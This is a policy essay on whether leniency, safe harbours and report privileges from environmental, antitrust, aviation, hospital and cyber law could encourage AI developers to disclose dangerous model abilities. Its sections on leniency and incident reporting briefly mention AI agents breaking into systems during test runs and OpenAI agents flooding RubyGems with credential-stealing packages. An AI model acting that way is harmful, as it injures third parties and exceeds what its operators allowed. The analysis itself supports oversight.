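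EPA still lists the same conditions, deadlines and reductions, but it now takes most disclosures through an online system that processes them automatically. The agency's willingness to punish violations may matter more than the policy's wording. Its December 2025 memo, *Reinforcing a Compliance First Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, makes timely compliance the main aim of inspections, investigations and enforcement. *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that the memo makes the Audit Policy more important. The memo could also make the policy less important, because companies that expect smaller penalties have less reason to report their own violations.

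### What companies report

Companies have used the Audit Policy widely. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 sites. According to EPA (2021), more than 10,000 organisations did so at nearly 28,000 sites from 1995 to 2020.

Most of the violations that companies disclosed involved paperwork. More than half fell under one law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to report on the hazardous chemicals they hold. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and they were more likely to concern reporting and less likely to concern emissions. The paper questioned the EPA's claims of success for this reason. Companies did disclose some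 more serious violations, including illegal shipments of hazardous waste and missing pollution control equipment.

The way the EPA calculates penalties may partly explain this. Suppose a company saved $2 million by leaving out a piece of equipment and would face another $5 million as punishment. If it reports itself and meets every condition, the EPA waives the $5 million, but the company still owes the $2 million. If it stays silent and the agency has a 20% chance of catching it, it expects to pay $1.4 million. Reporting saves money only if the chance of detection is above about 29%, or higher once the cost of installing the equipment is included. A company that forgot to file a form saved almost nothing, so it can report itself almost for free.

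An AI regulator would face a harder version of this problem. A developer that skipped a required test might gain several weeks' lead over its rivals, which could be worth far more than any fine. If the regulator recovered that gain, few developers would report their own violations. But if it let them keep the gain, a developer could skip the test, win the customers and then report itself. The regulator would also have to estimate the value of the lead, which is much less certain than the price of a filter.

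Companies seem more likely to report their own violations when a regulator is already watching them. Short and Toffel built a dataset of disclosures made under the Audit Policy. In *Turning Themselves In*, they report that a site was more likely to disclose a violation if the authorities had recently inspected it or taken enforcement action against it, or if it belonged to a narrow group targeted by an EPA initiative. Larger sites were also more likely to disclose. They found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but none that evidentiary privileges did. This is consistent with Guerrero and Innes's finding that privileges tended to reduce pollution, because a privilege may encourage a company to look for problems and fix them without telling anyone.

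Companies' own accounts also suggest that the prospect of inspection leads them to audit. The EPA cites a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, in which more than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. More than half of the respondents said they would audit more in return for reduced penalties, though they risked nothing by saying so and stood to benefit if the EPA believed them.

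### Whether companies that confess improve

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied sites covered by the federal Clean Air Act to see whether companies that used the policy went on to behave better. They matched each site that had reported itself with others in the same industry that had not, but that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The matched sample contained 19,986 sites, of which 688 had reported themselves. The study ran from two years before a disclosure to five years after.

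Toffel and Short counted abnormal releases, such as those from a ruptured tank, at sites that had to file data on toxic chemicals. Regular audits should prevent some of these releases by catching worn equipment and lapses in training. After disclosure, abnormal releases fell by 20% relative to the matched sites, or about 0.35 fewer a year at sites that had averaged 1.7.

The improvement was concentrated among sites with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. A clean record meant no official violation or enforcement action in the year of disclosure or the two years before. At sites with worse records, the estimated fall was 7%, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the study gives only moderate support to the idea that self-reporting is a good sign at some companies but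 not others.

Regulators also carried out 17% fewer inspections at sites that had reported themselves. Toffel and Short found a 23% fall for sites with clean records and no change for the others. Stafford's *Should you turn yourself in?*, which used data on hazardous waste, also found that companies that report themselves face fewer inspections, but the benefit was smaller for companies with good records than for those with poor ones. The two studies cover different environmental laws, and it is unclear which pattern is more typical. In the later journal version of their work, Toffel and Short (2011) again found that companies improved after reporting themselves and that regulators moved their attention elsewhere.

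The EPA never promised fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One official told Toffel and Short that the agency had to avoid seeming to pick on companies that used the policy. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a red flag. An AI company would also worry that disclosing a violation could lead to more inspections, and a promise of lower fines would not remove that worry.

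These studies do not show that leniency caused the improvement. A company that has just hired a better environmental manager may report more violations and also release less pollution, and matching sites on their past records does not rule this out. The release data also came from the companies themselves. Since every site in the sample could have used the policy, the results cannot show how many would have reported their violations without it.

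Toffel and Short explain why a confession might reveal something about a company. Joining a voluntary programme or publishing a code of conduct takes little effort, so careless companies can do it as easily as careful ones. Admitting a violation invites scrutiny that a careless company may not withstand. Leniency makes confessing less risky, so it should bring in more reports but make each one less informative about the company that sent it.

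A regulator also has to check whether companies keep the promises they make in return for leniency. In later research, Short and Toffel found that surveillance by regulators does more than threats to make companies keep promises to police themselves, according to *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Short adds that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". Outside evaluators could do the same in AI if developers give them access.

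### The race to confess to a cartel

Price fixing is a crime in the United States, and there is often little evidence of it beyond what the companies' own staff can supply. In 1978, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division first offered these companies leniency. Prosecutors decided each case at their discretion, and a company could not qualify once an investigation had begun. About one company a year applied.

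In 1993 the division made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel that prosecutors were not yet investigating, if it met the other conditions. It also made leniency possible for companies that came forward after an investigation had begun, and extended protection to employees who cooperated. Applications rose to more than one a month. Because the division made these changes together, it is unclear which contributed most to the rise, but companies could now predict much better how they would be treated if they confessed.

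Only one company in each cartel can receive this leniency. Suppose two companies have fixed prices and each faces a $100 million fine if prosecutors learn of it. Confessing first would spare a company the fine but cost it $15 million in damages and lost business. If prosecutors have a 10% chance of finding the cartel unaided, and each company trusts the other not to confess, silence has an expected cost of $10 million and both stay silent. But if one company thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will confess, its expected cost of silence rises to $19 million, and it should confess. In this example, confessing becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 6%. The possibility that the other company will confess therefore raises each company's risk of exposure, even if prosecutors get no better at finding cartels.

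Leniency from prosecutors did not protect a company from lawsuits. Customers who paid too much can claim three times their loss, and they can claim it from any member of the cartel, even for sales that other members made. Under the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004, a company that has received leniency and cooperates satisfactorily with the customers in their lawsuit owes only the actual damages from its own sales. The other members remain liable for the rest, so the customers' claims keep most of their value. This would be hard to copy for AI, because if a legislature reduced what the water-plant developer owed, the residents would often have nobody else to collect the difference from.

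The Antitrust Division tightened its terms in April 2022. A company must now report promptly once it discovers the cartel, and use its best efforts to remedy the harm and improve its compliance programme. It can therefore no longer hold back its evidence until a rival seems likely to confess. But a company that has already delayed may decide it is too late to come forward.

The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller estimated it indirectly from the number of cartels discovered over time. If the 1993 programme exposed more cartels, discoveries should have jumped soon after it began, and if it also discouraged companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later have fallen below their old level. Miller found this pattern in about twenty years of American cases. His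 model implies that leniency raised the rate of cartel detection by 62% and cut the rate of cartel formation by 59%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and on a single policy change, so anything else that altered cartel enforcement in the same years could account for part of the effect.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researchers set the rules. Hinloopen and Soetevent, in *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008), had people play competing companies that could agree on prices. Leniency led to fewer cartels, and those that formed were less stable. Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo also found fewer cartels in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), but in their experiment the surviving cartels became more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when players who reported a cartel received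 a reward. The players risked small sums and had no lawyers, shareholders or customers, so these results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### When a developer has no accomplice

The antitrust results probably do not apply to most AI warnings, because they depend on a second company that holds the same evidence and can gain by reporting it first. The water-plant developer has no such partner, so an offer of leniency would not make it more likely to be caught. A regulator that offered the same penalty reduction that works on cartels would therefore get fewer confessions.

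Giving leniency only to the first developer to report a dangerous ability that several developers' models share would probably backfire. A legislature might do this to make developers race to report, but a regulator needs to know about every model with the ability, and the second and third developers would get no leniency for reporting theirs. In a cartel case, one confession can expose everyone involved, but one developer's test reveals little about a rival's model beyond a reason to check it.

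A developer with no accomplices may still need to report a violation before someone else does. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI did, so under a condition like the EPA's, OpenAI might have been too late for leniency if the authorities had already started to investigate or were about to trace the attack. Anthropic would have had a better claim to leniency for the break-ins it found in its past test runs, because some of the victims had not noticed them.

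A developer's own employees are the people most likely to report a violation to the regulator before the company does. The EPA's condition on whistleblowers gives executives a reason to act quickly, since the company can lose its leniency if an engineer emails the regulator first. But it could also make a company more secretive, because managers might restrict test results to a few trusted people so that nobody else can report them.

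Angelucci and Han analysed how to divide leniency between a company and its staff when employees commit the harmful act. In their model, an employee who confesses should receive full amnesty if employees are indifferent to risk. The confessing employee's employer should receive a partial reduction in its penalty, which makes enforcement cheaper. An employer that monitors its staff and reports one of them should also get a partial reduction, while the employee receives the full punishment. Employees who keep quiet then face a greater risk, because their employer has a reason to turn them in.

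This comes closer to recreating, within a single company, the race among cartel members to report first, and it suggests that a safe harbour for developers could work alongside protection for whistleblowers. The approach fits AI imperfectly, though. An engineer who finds a dangerous ability has usually done nothing wrong, and the decision to keep selling the model may come from the chief executive, who also controls what the company reports.

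The Justice Department's general policy on corporate crime may be a better precedent than its antitrust programme, because a company can use it even if it has no accomplice who might report first. Prosecutors will normally decline to charge a company that qualifies. *What healthcare entities should know before self-disclosing*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, lists four requirements. The company must voluntarily report the misconduct to the right part of the department, cooperate fully, put things right promptly, and have no aggravating factors or recent record of offending. Aggravating factors include especially serious or pervasive misconduct and severe harm. A criminal judgment or settlement counts against the company if it dates from the past five years or was based on similar misconduct.

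This policy's treatment of harm suits early warnings better than the EPA's. The EPA can refuse leniency because a violation might have been dangerous, even if nobody was hurt. The Justice Department's factor, as McDermott describes it, concerns harm that the misconduct caused. A developer that reported before anyone was harmed would not lose its protection on that ground, so it would have a reason to report quickly. A safe harbour that used this approach could still exclude developers that deliberately broke the rules.

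### Leniency in AI laws and proposals

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids companies from developing or deploying AI systems for certain purposes, such as inciting people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A court may not find a company liable under the Act if the company discovered the violation through feedback, through testing or by following a state agency's guidelines. Testing includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The protection also applies if the company discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

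The Texas defence rewards a company for looking for violations, but it does not require the company to tell the attorney general what it found, and it does not mention fixing the problem. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. The defence may add little in practice, because the main prohibitions cover intentional conduct. A company that is surprised by what its tests reveal can often argue that it did not intend the result and so broke no rule.

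As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. A company had an affirmative defence if it discovered and cured a violation as a result of user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and if it also complied with NIST's AI risk management framework or an equivalent. The company did not have to report the violation to use this defence, but developers had a separate duty to tell the attorney general within 90 days if they found that their system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so.

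A company therefore had to look for problems and fix them to use Colorado's defence, and in the most important cases the law also required it to disclose them. That combination is better than Texas's. But in 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers later debated replacing it, so anyone borrowing the wording should check which parts survive.

Both defences apply only to the attorney general's claims under those Acts, so neither would help the water-plant developer against the residents.

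The European Union's AI Act instead involves the regulator from the start, through regulatory sandboxes, which let companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before putting them on the market. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for infringing the Act. If authorities responsible for other laws took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance, they cannot fine the company under those laws either. The company remains liable for any damage to third parties, and the authority can suspend the testing if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot adequately reduce.

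A sandbox removes much of the fear of self-reporting, because the authority learns about problems as they appear and the company does not have to decide whether to report them. But it protects only supervised projects. The water-plant model was already on sale, so its developer would need another form of leniency. The authority would also need enough skilled staff to supervise a frontier developer closely. Its guidance would have to be good, because a company that follows it avoids the fine even if the guidance is wrong.

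Outside auditors could supply some of that expertise. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with secure access to confidential information check developers' claims about safety and security. They recommend that governments and developers create "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify. The protection should also not leave a liability gap, which could mean that someone must still be held responsible for the harm if an auditor misses a danger.

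This proposal, like the earlier one from Longpre and colleagues, is mainly meant to make it safe to examine a developer. It does not reduce fines for developers that report themselves, but it could still improve a leniency rule. The EPA lets a company earn the full reduction through its own audits, while Brundage and colleagues doubt that outsiders should trust AI companies to audit themselves. A legislature could reserve the full reduction for violations found through an independent audit and give a smaller one for those the company found alone.

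The audit would have to be thorough. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and at the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the fourth could they rule out significant deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Developers can influence the timing and scope of outside assessments, and whether anyone publishes the results. If a law gave full credit for any audit, a developer could choose a narrow one and keep the auditors away from the model it was most worried about.

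A drafter would also have to decide when an auditor's knowledge counts as the developer's. The EPA's 21-day reporting period can start when a company's agents learn of a violation, and the EPA may treat contractors working on site as agents. Under the same rule, an auditor's finding could start the reporting period before anyone at the developer had read it. Executives could then not delay the deadline by leaving a report unopened, but they would have a reason to keep auditors off the premises.

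## Protecting a report from being used against the company that made it

Leniency does not stop the residents from using the developer's report against it in court. Some laws restrict what others can do with a report while leaving the person or organisation that submitted it liable for what went wrong. In the United States, pilots, hospitals and companies that share information about cyber threats all have some protection of this kind.

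### Why pilots send their mistakes to NASA

In autumn 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, narrowly missed a mountaintop because its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. The airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing 92 people (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

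The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, started a reporting programme the following year, but few people used it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this partly to pilots' distrust of the FAA, which they believed had manipulated or left out data from an earlier joint study of near collisions. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would put people off. It therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

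A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude can report it to NASA on a form with a strip that carries the pilot's name. NASA may use the strip to ask for more detail, then stamps it and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete anything in the report that could identify the pilot or anyone else involved. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

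In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to ask NASA for any other report. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using a report, or any information derived from it, in enforcement. On a plain reading, the FAA could not use a report to find a radar recording and then punish the pilot based on that recording.

The FAA can still act on evidence from another source, such as a controller's complaint. It may then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot meets certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years, and must prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she learned or should have learned of it.

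ASRS combines a ban on using the report with a form of leniency. Both cover near misses but not accidents, which investigators would examine anyway. An AI law with the same limit would protect a report of the water-plant memo only if the developer sent the report before an attack.

### What the aviation record shows

The original waiver was broader, because a single report protected everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He told Congress that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

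Supporters replied that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters. John Burton, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. The two sides agreed on a compromise in which the waiver would cover only the person who filed the report, and only if that person had no earlier violation. The FAA would still investigate and could record a violation.

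Eisenbraun's history contains some evidence that protection increases reporting. The FAA ran an earlier scheme for reporting near collisions from 1968 to 1971. Reports fell sharply after the agency withdrew immunity, and it eventually abandoned the scheme. When NASA took over the later programme, reports rose about tenfold. By 1979 the programme was receiving more than 5,000 a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected.

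Most of this evidence comes from people who were defending the waiver before Congress, and it cannot isolate the waiver's effect. Eisenbraun traces the waiver to a 1975 FAA circular, so the agency seems to have offered it before NASA was involved, when hardly anyone was reporting. Sending the reports to a trusted body may have mattered more than the waiver. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also began recommending the programme to their members at about the same time.

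The system survived the narrower waiver. NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although air travel has grown and pilots can file online. The volume also doesn't prove that pilots are candid, since a cautious pilot may file a report only to avoid a penalty.

The effect on safety is harder to measure. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. One early alert came after controllers near Las Vegas twice directed pilots to fly at 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The FAA changed its procedures. But Bond said in 1979 that his regional directors had learned nothing significant from the system. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

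### How much of this a company could use

ASRS protects individuals, so only part of it would work for an AI company. Airlines disclose their own violations to the FAA under a separate programme, which requires them to fix the problem. The FAA can remove a pilot's main worry, losing a licence, but the water-plant developer worries more about damages, which a regulator cannot waive.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a description of a test may reveal which one ran it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* and suggest removing names from the versions that go to other developers and outside experts. The government would still know who sent each report.

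The inadvertence condition would need rewriting too. A pilot who misreads an altimeter may correct the mistake within a minute. A company may miss a dangerous ability by accident, but if it keeps selling the model for weeks after reading the memo, it does so deliberately. A drafter could apply the condition to how the danger arose and set separate rules for what the company did once it knew.

The separation between NASA and the FAA would transfer better. A developer might speak more freely to a technical body that cannot fine it. But NASA rarely needs to tell the FAA which pilot made a mistake, whereas someone may have to restrict the water-plant model within days. The technical body would therefore have to tell the regulator which model was dangerous. The law could let the regulator use that information to reduce the danger but not to seek a penalty.

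Engineers at AI companies could use a system closer to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). An engineer could describe a near miss to an outside body, which would remove the names and look for similar reports from other developers. But engineers would probably fear their employer most, and ASRS doesn't protect people who report from being fired.

In European aviation law, Regulation 376/2014 defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Staff must report certain serious occurrences and may report others. Employers may not penalise them on the basis of a report, except in cases of wilful misconduct, or of serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

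As it applies in the United Kingdom, the article headed *Protection of the information source* bars the aviation regulator from bringing proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that it knows about only because someone reported them. This does not override criminal law. The protection covers compulsory reports as well as voluntary ones, which makes it a useful precedent for AI, where more and more laws require companies to report incidents.

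The words "only because" leave a gap, since an authority can still act if it learns of the same infringement from someone else. OpenAI would have gained little from such a rule after the July 2026 break-in, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it publicly.

### What hospitals can keep out of court

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a closer model for AI companies because it protects organisations as well as individuals. It created a federal evidentiary privilege for "patient safety work product", mainly reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation. These organisations are outside bodies that study errors from many hospitals and advise them.

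Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. The patient's chart records the dose. The hospital then investigates, concludes that it had stored two similar vials side by side and sends its analysis to a patient safety organisation. If the patient's family sues, they can obtain the chart, question the nurse under oath and hire an expert to explain what went wrong. They generally cannot obtain the analysis or use it at trial.

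The privilege also applies against regulators and licensing boards. It has narrow exceptions, including one that lets a judge release material containing evidence of a crime if the material is important to the case and not reasonably available elsewhere. The privilege does not cover medical records, billing records and other original documents, or any information that exists separately from the hospital's safety reporting system. Sending a copy of such a document to a patient safety organisation does not make it privileged.

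Courts have disagreed about records that serve two purposes. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to let the state's pharmacy regulator obtain incident reports that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had prepared for a patient safety organisation. Florida's Supreme Court read the privilege more narrowly in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), holding that a patient could obtain incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep, even though the hospital had put them in its safety reporting system. Florida's constitution also gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents.

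In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), Kentucky's Supreme Court sought a middle position by letting a hospital collect information in its privileged system as long as it also met its reporting duties to the state. If the hospital had not met them, a judge could inspect the material privately and release what should have been in the state reports. In guidance issued the same year, the federal health department said that records prepared to meet an outside legal duty do not qualify for the privilege. But in 2024, a federal appeals court held in *In re BayCare Medical Group* that a document could be privileged even if the hospital also used it for other purposes.

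An AI law that requires incident reports and also creates a privilege for safety reports could leave it unclear whether the required reports are privileged, and against whom. The drafter should specify both. Otherwise developers will not know until a court rules, perhaps years after they have had to decide what to write down.

Many hospitals have used the 2005 Act. In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped them prevent safety events. This is the hospitals' own opinion, and the survey could not show how many would have shared their analyses without the privilege.

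### Protecting exchanges between companies

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical details of cyber threats with the federal government or each other. A bank that spots an attacker's method can warn its competitors without breaching antitrust law, and nobody can sue it for sharing the warning as long as it follows the Act's rules. If the bank sends the information to the government, the public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests, and regulators may not use it in enforcement against the bank's lawful activities.

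None of this protects the bank from liability for a break-in. If poor security let the attacker steal customers' savings, the customers can still sue. The Act covers only the legal risks that sharing creates, so Congress could pass it without deciding who should pay for cyberattacks.

The legal protection has not guaranteed participation. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators passing through the department's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the Act was in force throughout. A major reason was that one federal agency had stopped contributing.

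Congress has since let the Act lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Companies could still share information during those periods, but the Act did not protect what they newly shared. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange such information. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share.

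This is weak evidence that the protection matters less than its supporters claim, because it is one person's impression, the lapses were short, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection. One Senate bill would have made it retroactive. Industry takes the opposite view. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty. They want the Act extended until 2035, which the House has approved as part of a defence bill. A stopgap law keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, but a Senate dispute over an unrelated free speech provision has held up a longer extension.

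A developer might already be able to use the Act for part of the water-plant memo. If the model had found a particular flaw in the control software, its details would probably qualify as threat information. A general finding that the model was good at breaking into such software would be less likely to qualify. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

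An older law, the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998, protected companies' statements about a danger that had not yet materialised. Many computers in the 1990s stored years as two digits, and nobody knew how many would fail on 1 January 2000. Customers asked suppliers whether their products would keep working, but suppliers feared that their answers might be used in a lawsuit. The Act let a company label a written statement as a readiness disclosure. A plaintiff then generally could not use the statement against the company to prove that its contents were true.

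The 1998 Act also protected a company from liability for a wrong statement unless the plaintiff had clear and convincing evidence that the company knew the statement was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about its accuracy. Companies remained liable under the Act for products that failed, though a separate law in 1999 limited lawsuits over those failures. It is hard to say how much difference the 1998 Act made, because companies also faced a fixed deadline and anxious customers.

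The labelling rule would suit AI developers, since everyone would know from the start which document was protected. The 1998 Act's expiry date would be harder to copy. The Act covered statements only until July 2001, by which time most of the danger had passed. AI risks have no such end date, and a protection that Congress has to keep renewing can lapse, as the lapses in the cyber law show.

### When an apology leads to a lawsuit

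Most American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. Some protect only expressions of sympathy, while others also protect admissions of fault. Lawmakers hoped that doctors would apologise more and that patients would then be less likely to sue.

Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied how apology laws affect malpractice claims in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), using eight years of data from a national malpractice insurer that covered 90% of American doctors in one specialty. Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. Among surgeons, the laws had no substantial effect on either.

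The likely explanation is that patients can learn from an apology that a mistake happened. They cannot quote the apology in court, but they can hire a lawyer and look for other evidence. Patients may already suspect an error when an operation goes wrong, so they may learn less from a surgeon's apology. This is an inference, because the study had no direct observations of the apologies.

Earlier work by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu was more favourable, finding that apology laws led to faster settlements and smaller payments, especially for severe injuries. But they used a national database that records only claims that led to a payment. The insurer's data also included claims that didn't, so it is better suited to showing whether more patients sued.

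A developer could face the same problem if it told the public about the water-plant memo. Even if the law kept the announcement out of court, residents who later fell ill would know which company to investigate. An evidentiary privilege therefore protects a developer more when the report is confidential. This may help explain why hospitals and pilots use their reporting systems willingly, since neither has to tell the public who made the mistake. It also fits the research on state environmental audit privileges, which may have encouraged investigation more than disclosure.

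### Proposals for AI reports

Kolt and colleagues want developers to send governments the results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous abilities and accounts of harm and near misses. They recognise that this could expose developers to lawsuits, and that a duty to disclose test results might discourage some from testing rigorously. They therefore propose safe harbours that protect developers from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework".

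Protecting a report from being used against the developer could mean several things. The law could protect the developer only from being sued for sharing information, as the cyber law does. It could also keep the report out of court, or protect the developer from claims over the danger it reported. Kolt and colleagues suggest environmental and financial rules as models, but these differ considerably, so a legislature would have to choose. The narrowest protection would not affect the residents' lawsuit, and the broadest would take away their compensation. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit from such a law.

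The proposal also gives developers a commercial reason to take part, because only those that contribute safety information would receive it from others. The water-plant developer, for example, might learn of dangers its rivals had found. Sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting would discourage companies from claiming protection for a misleading account.

Fear of liability has persisted since 2024. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2026 that experts see uncertainty over liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. The office listed long-term liability protection for sharing among 16 policy options. This shows what the experts believe, but it does not measure how many reports companies have withheld.

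The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that a report therefore does not in itself lead to a fine or liability. But the authorities could still penalise a violation that the report revealed.

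OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The no-admission statement was evidently not enough to get OpenAI to report that incident, but a stronger protection might not have been enough either. LawAI points out that the law is unclear about which AI incidents companies must report, so OpenAI may have believed it had no duty to report this one.

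The stronger of LawAI's two suggestions for encouraging developers to report is a safe harbour modelled on aviation, which would protect a developer that reported an incident from sanctions. It would protect developers more than the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects pilots unless it also excluded deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. Without those exclusions, a developer could knowingly break a safety rule, report the result and escape the fine.

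The softer option is for the AI Office to promise that it will treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and concentrate on monitoring them instead of punishing them. The AI Office could do this through guidance, without new legislation, and it already takes a similar approach to companies that follow the Code of Practice. But it could later withdraw the promise, just as the EPA could withdraw its leniency policy. The AI Office would also struggle to tell whether a company had reported all its incidents or only the ones it expected others to discover.

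Neither option would affect a lawsuit by injured people. A developer that mainly fears such lawsuits would also need a privilege.

### Separating the facts from the report

A privilege that keeps a company's report out of court can deprive victims of evidence. The residents who fell ill after the water-plant attack would need to show what the developer knew about its model, and the developer's report to the regulator might be the clearest account of that.

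The hospital law protects the report but not the facts in it. The same is true of communications between lawyers and their clients. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that clients cannot withhold a fact merely because they told it to a lawyer. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would have to hand over its test logs and the messages in which managers discussed whether to restrict the model. Its staff would have to say under oath what the test had shown and when they learned of it. The residents could not demand the report or the analysis staff prepared for it.

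The original memo would not be privileged under this rule, because staff wrote it before anyone had decided to tell the regulator. Reporting would leave the company in roughly the same legal position as if it had not reported. That is a sensible aim for this kind of protection, but it may disappoint the company's lawyers, since the memo is the document that worries them most.

A legislature could extend the privilege to the memo and the test results. Developers might then investigate more freely, but the residents would lose the evidence they needed to prove negligence or recklessness. One better way to address developers' fear of writing things down would be the rule van der Merwe and colleagues suggest, under which a court would treat investigating and documenting a risk as evidence of care.

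Separating facts from reports is easier in a hospital than in an AI company. Hospitals have to keep charts for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, so a family can usually find the dose a patient received without seeing the hospital's analysis. An AI developer may have no equivalent, and could have staff enter test results directly into a report for the regulator, leaving no separate record of what they found. The law should therefore protect a report only if the developer also keeps an ordinary factual record that plaintiffs can obtain. That record should identify the model version, describe the test and its results, and list who learned of the results and when.

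Access to the facts does little for people who do not know that AI was involved in their injury. If a report is confidential, the regulator could know that a particular model helped the attacker while the residents have no idea whom to sue. The law could allow or require the regulator to tell them and still keep the report itself out of court. Some developers would object, and the apology study suggests that they would be right to expect more lawsuits. But those lawsuits would arise because people had learned who injured them, and preventing that is a poor reason for secrecy.

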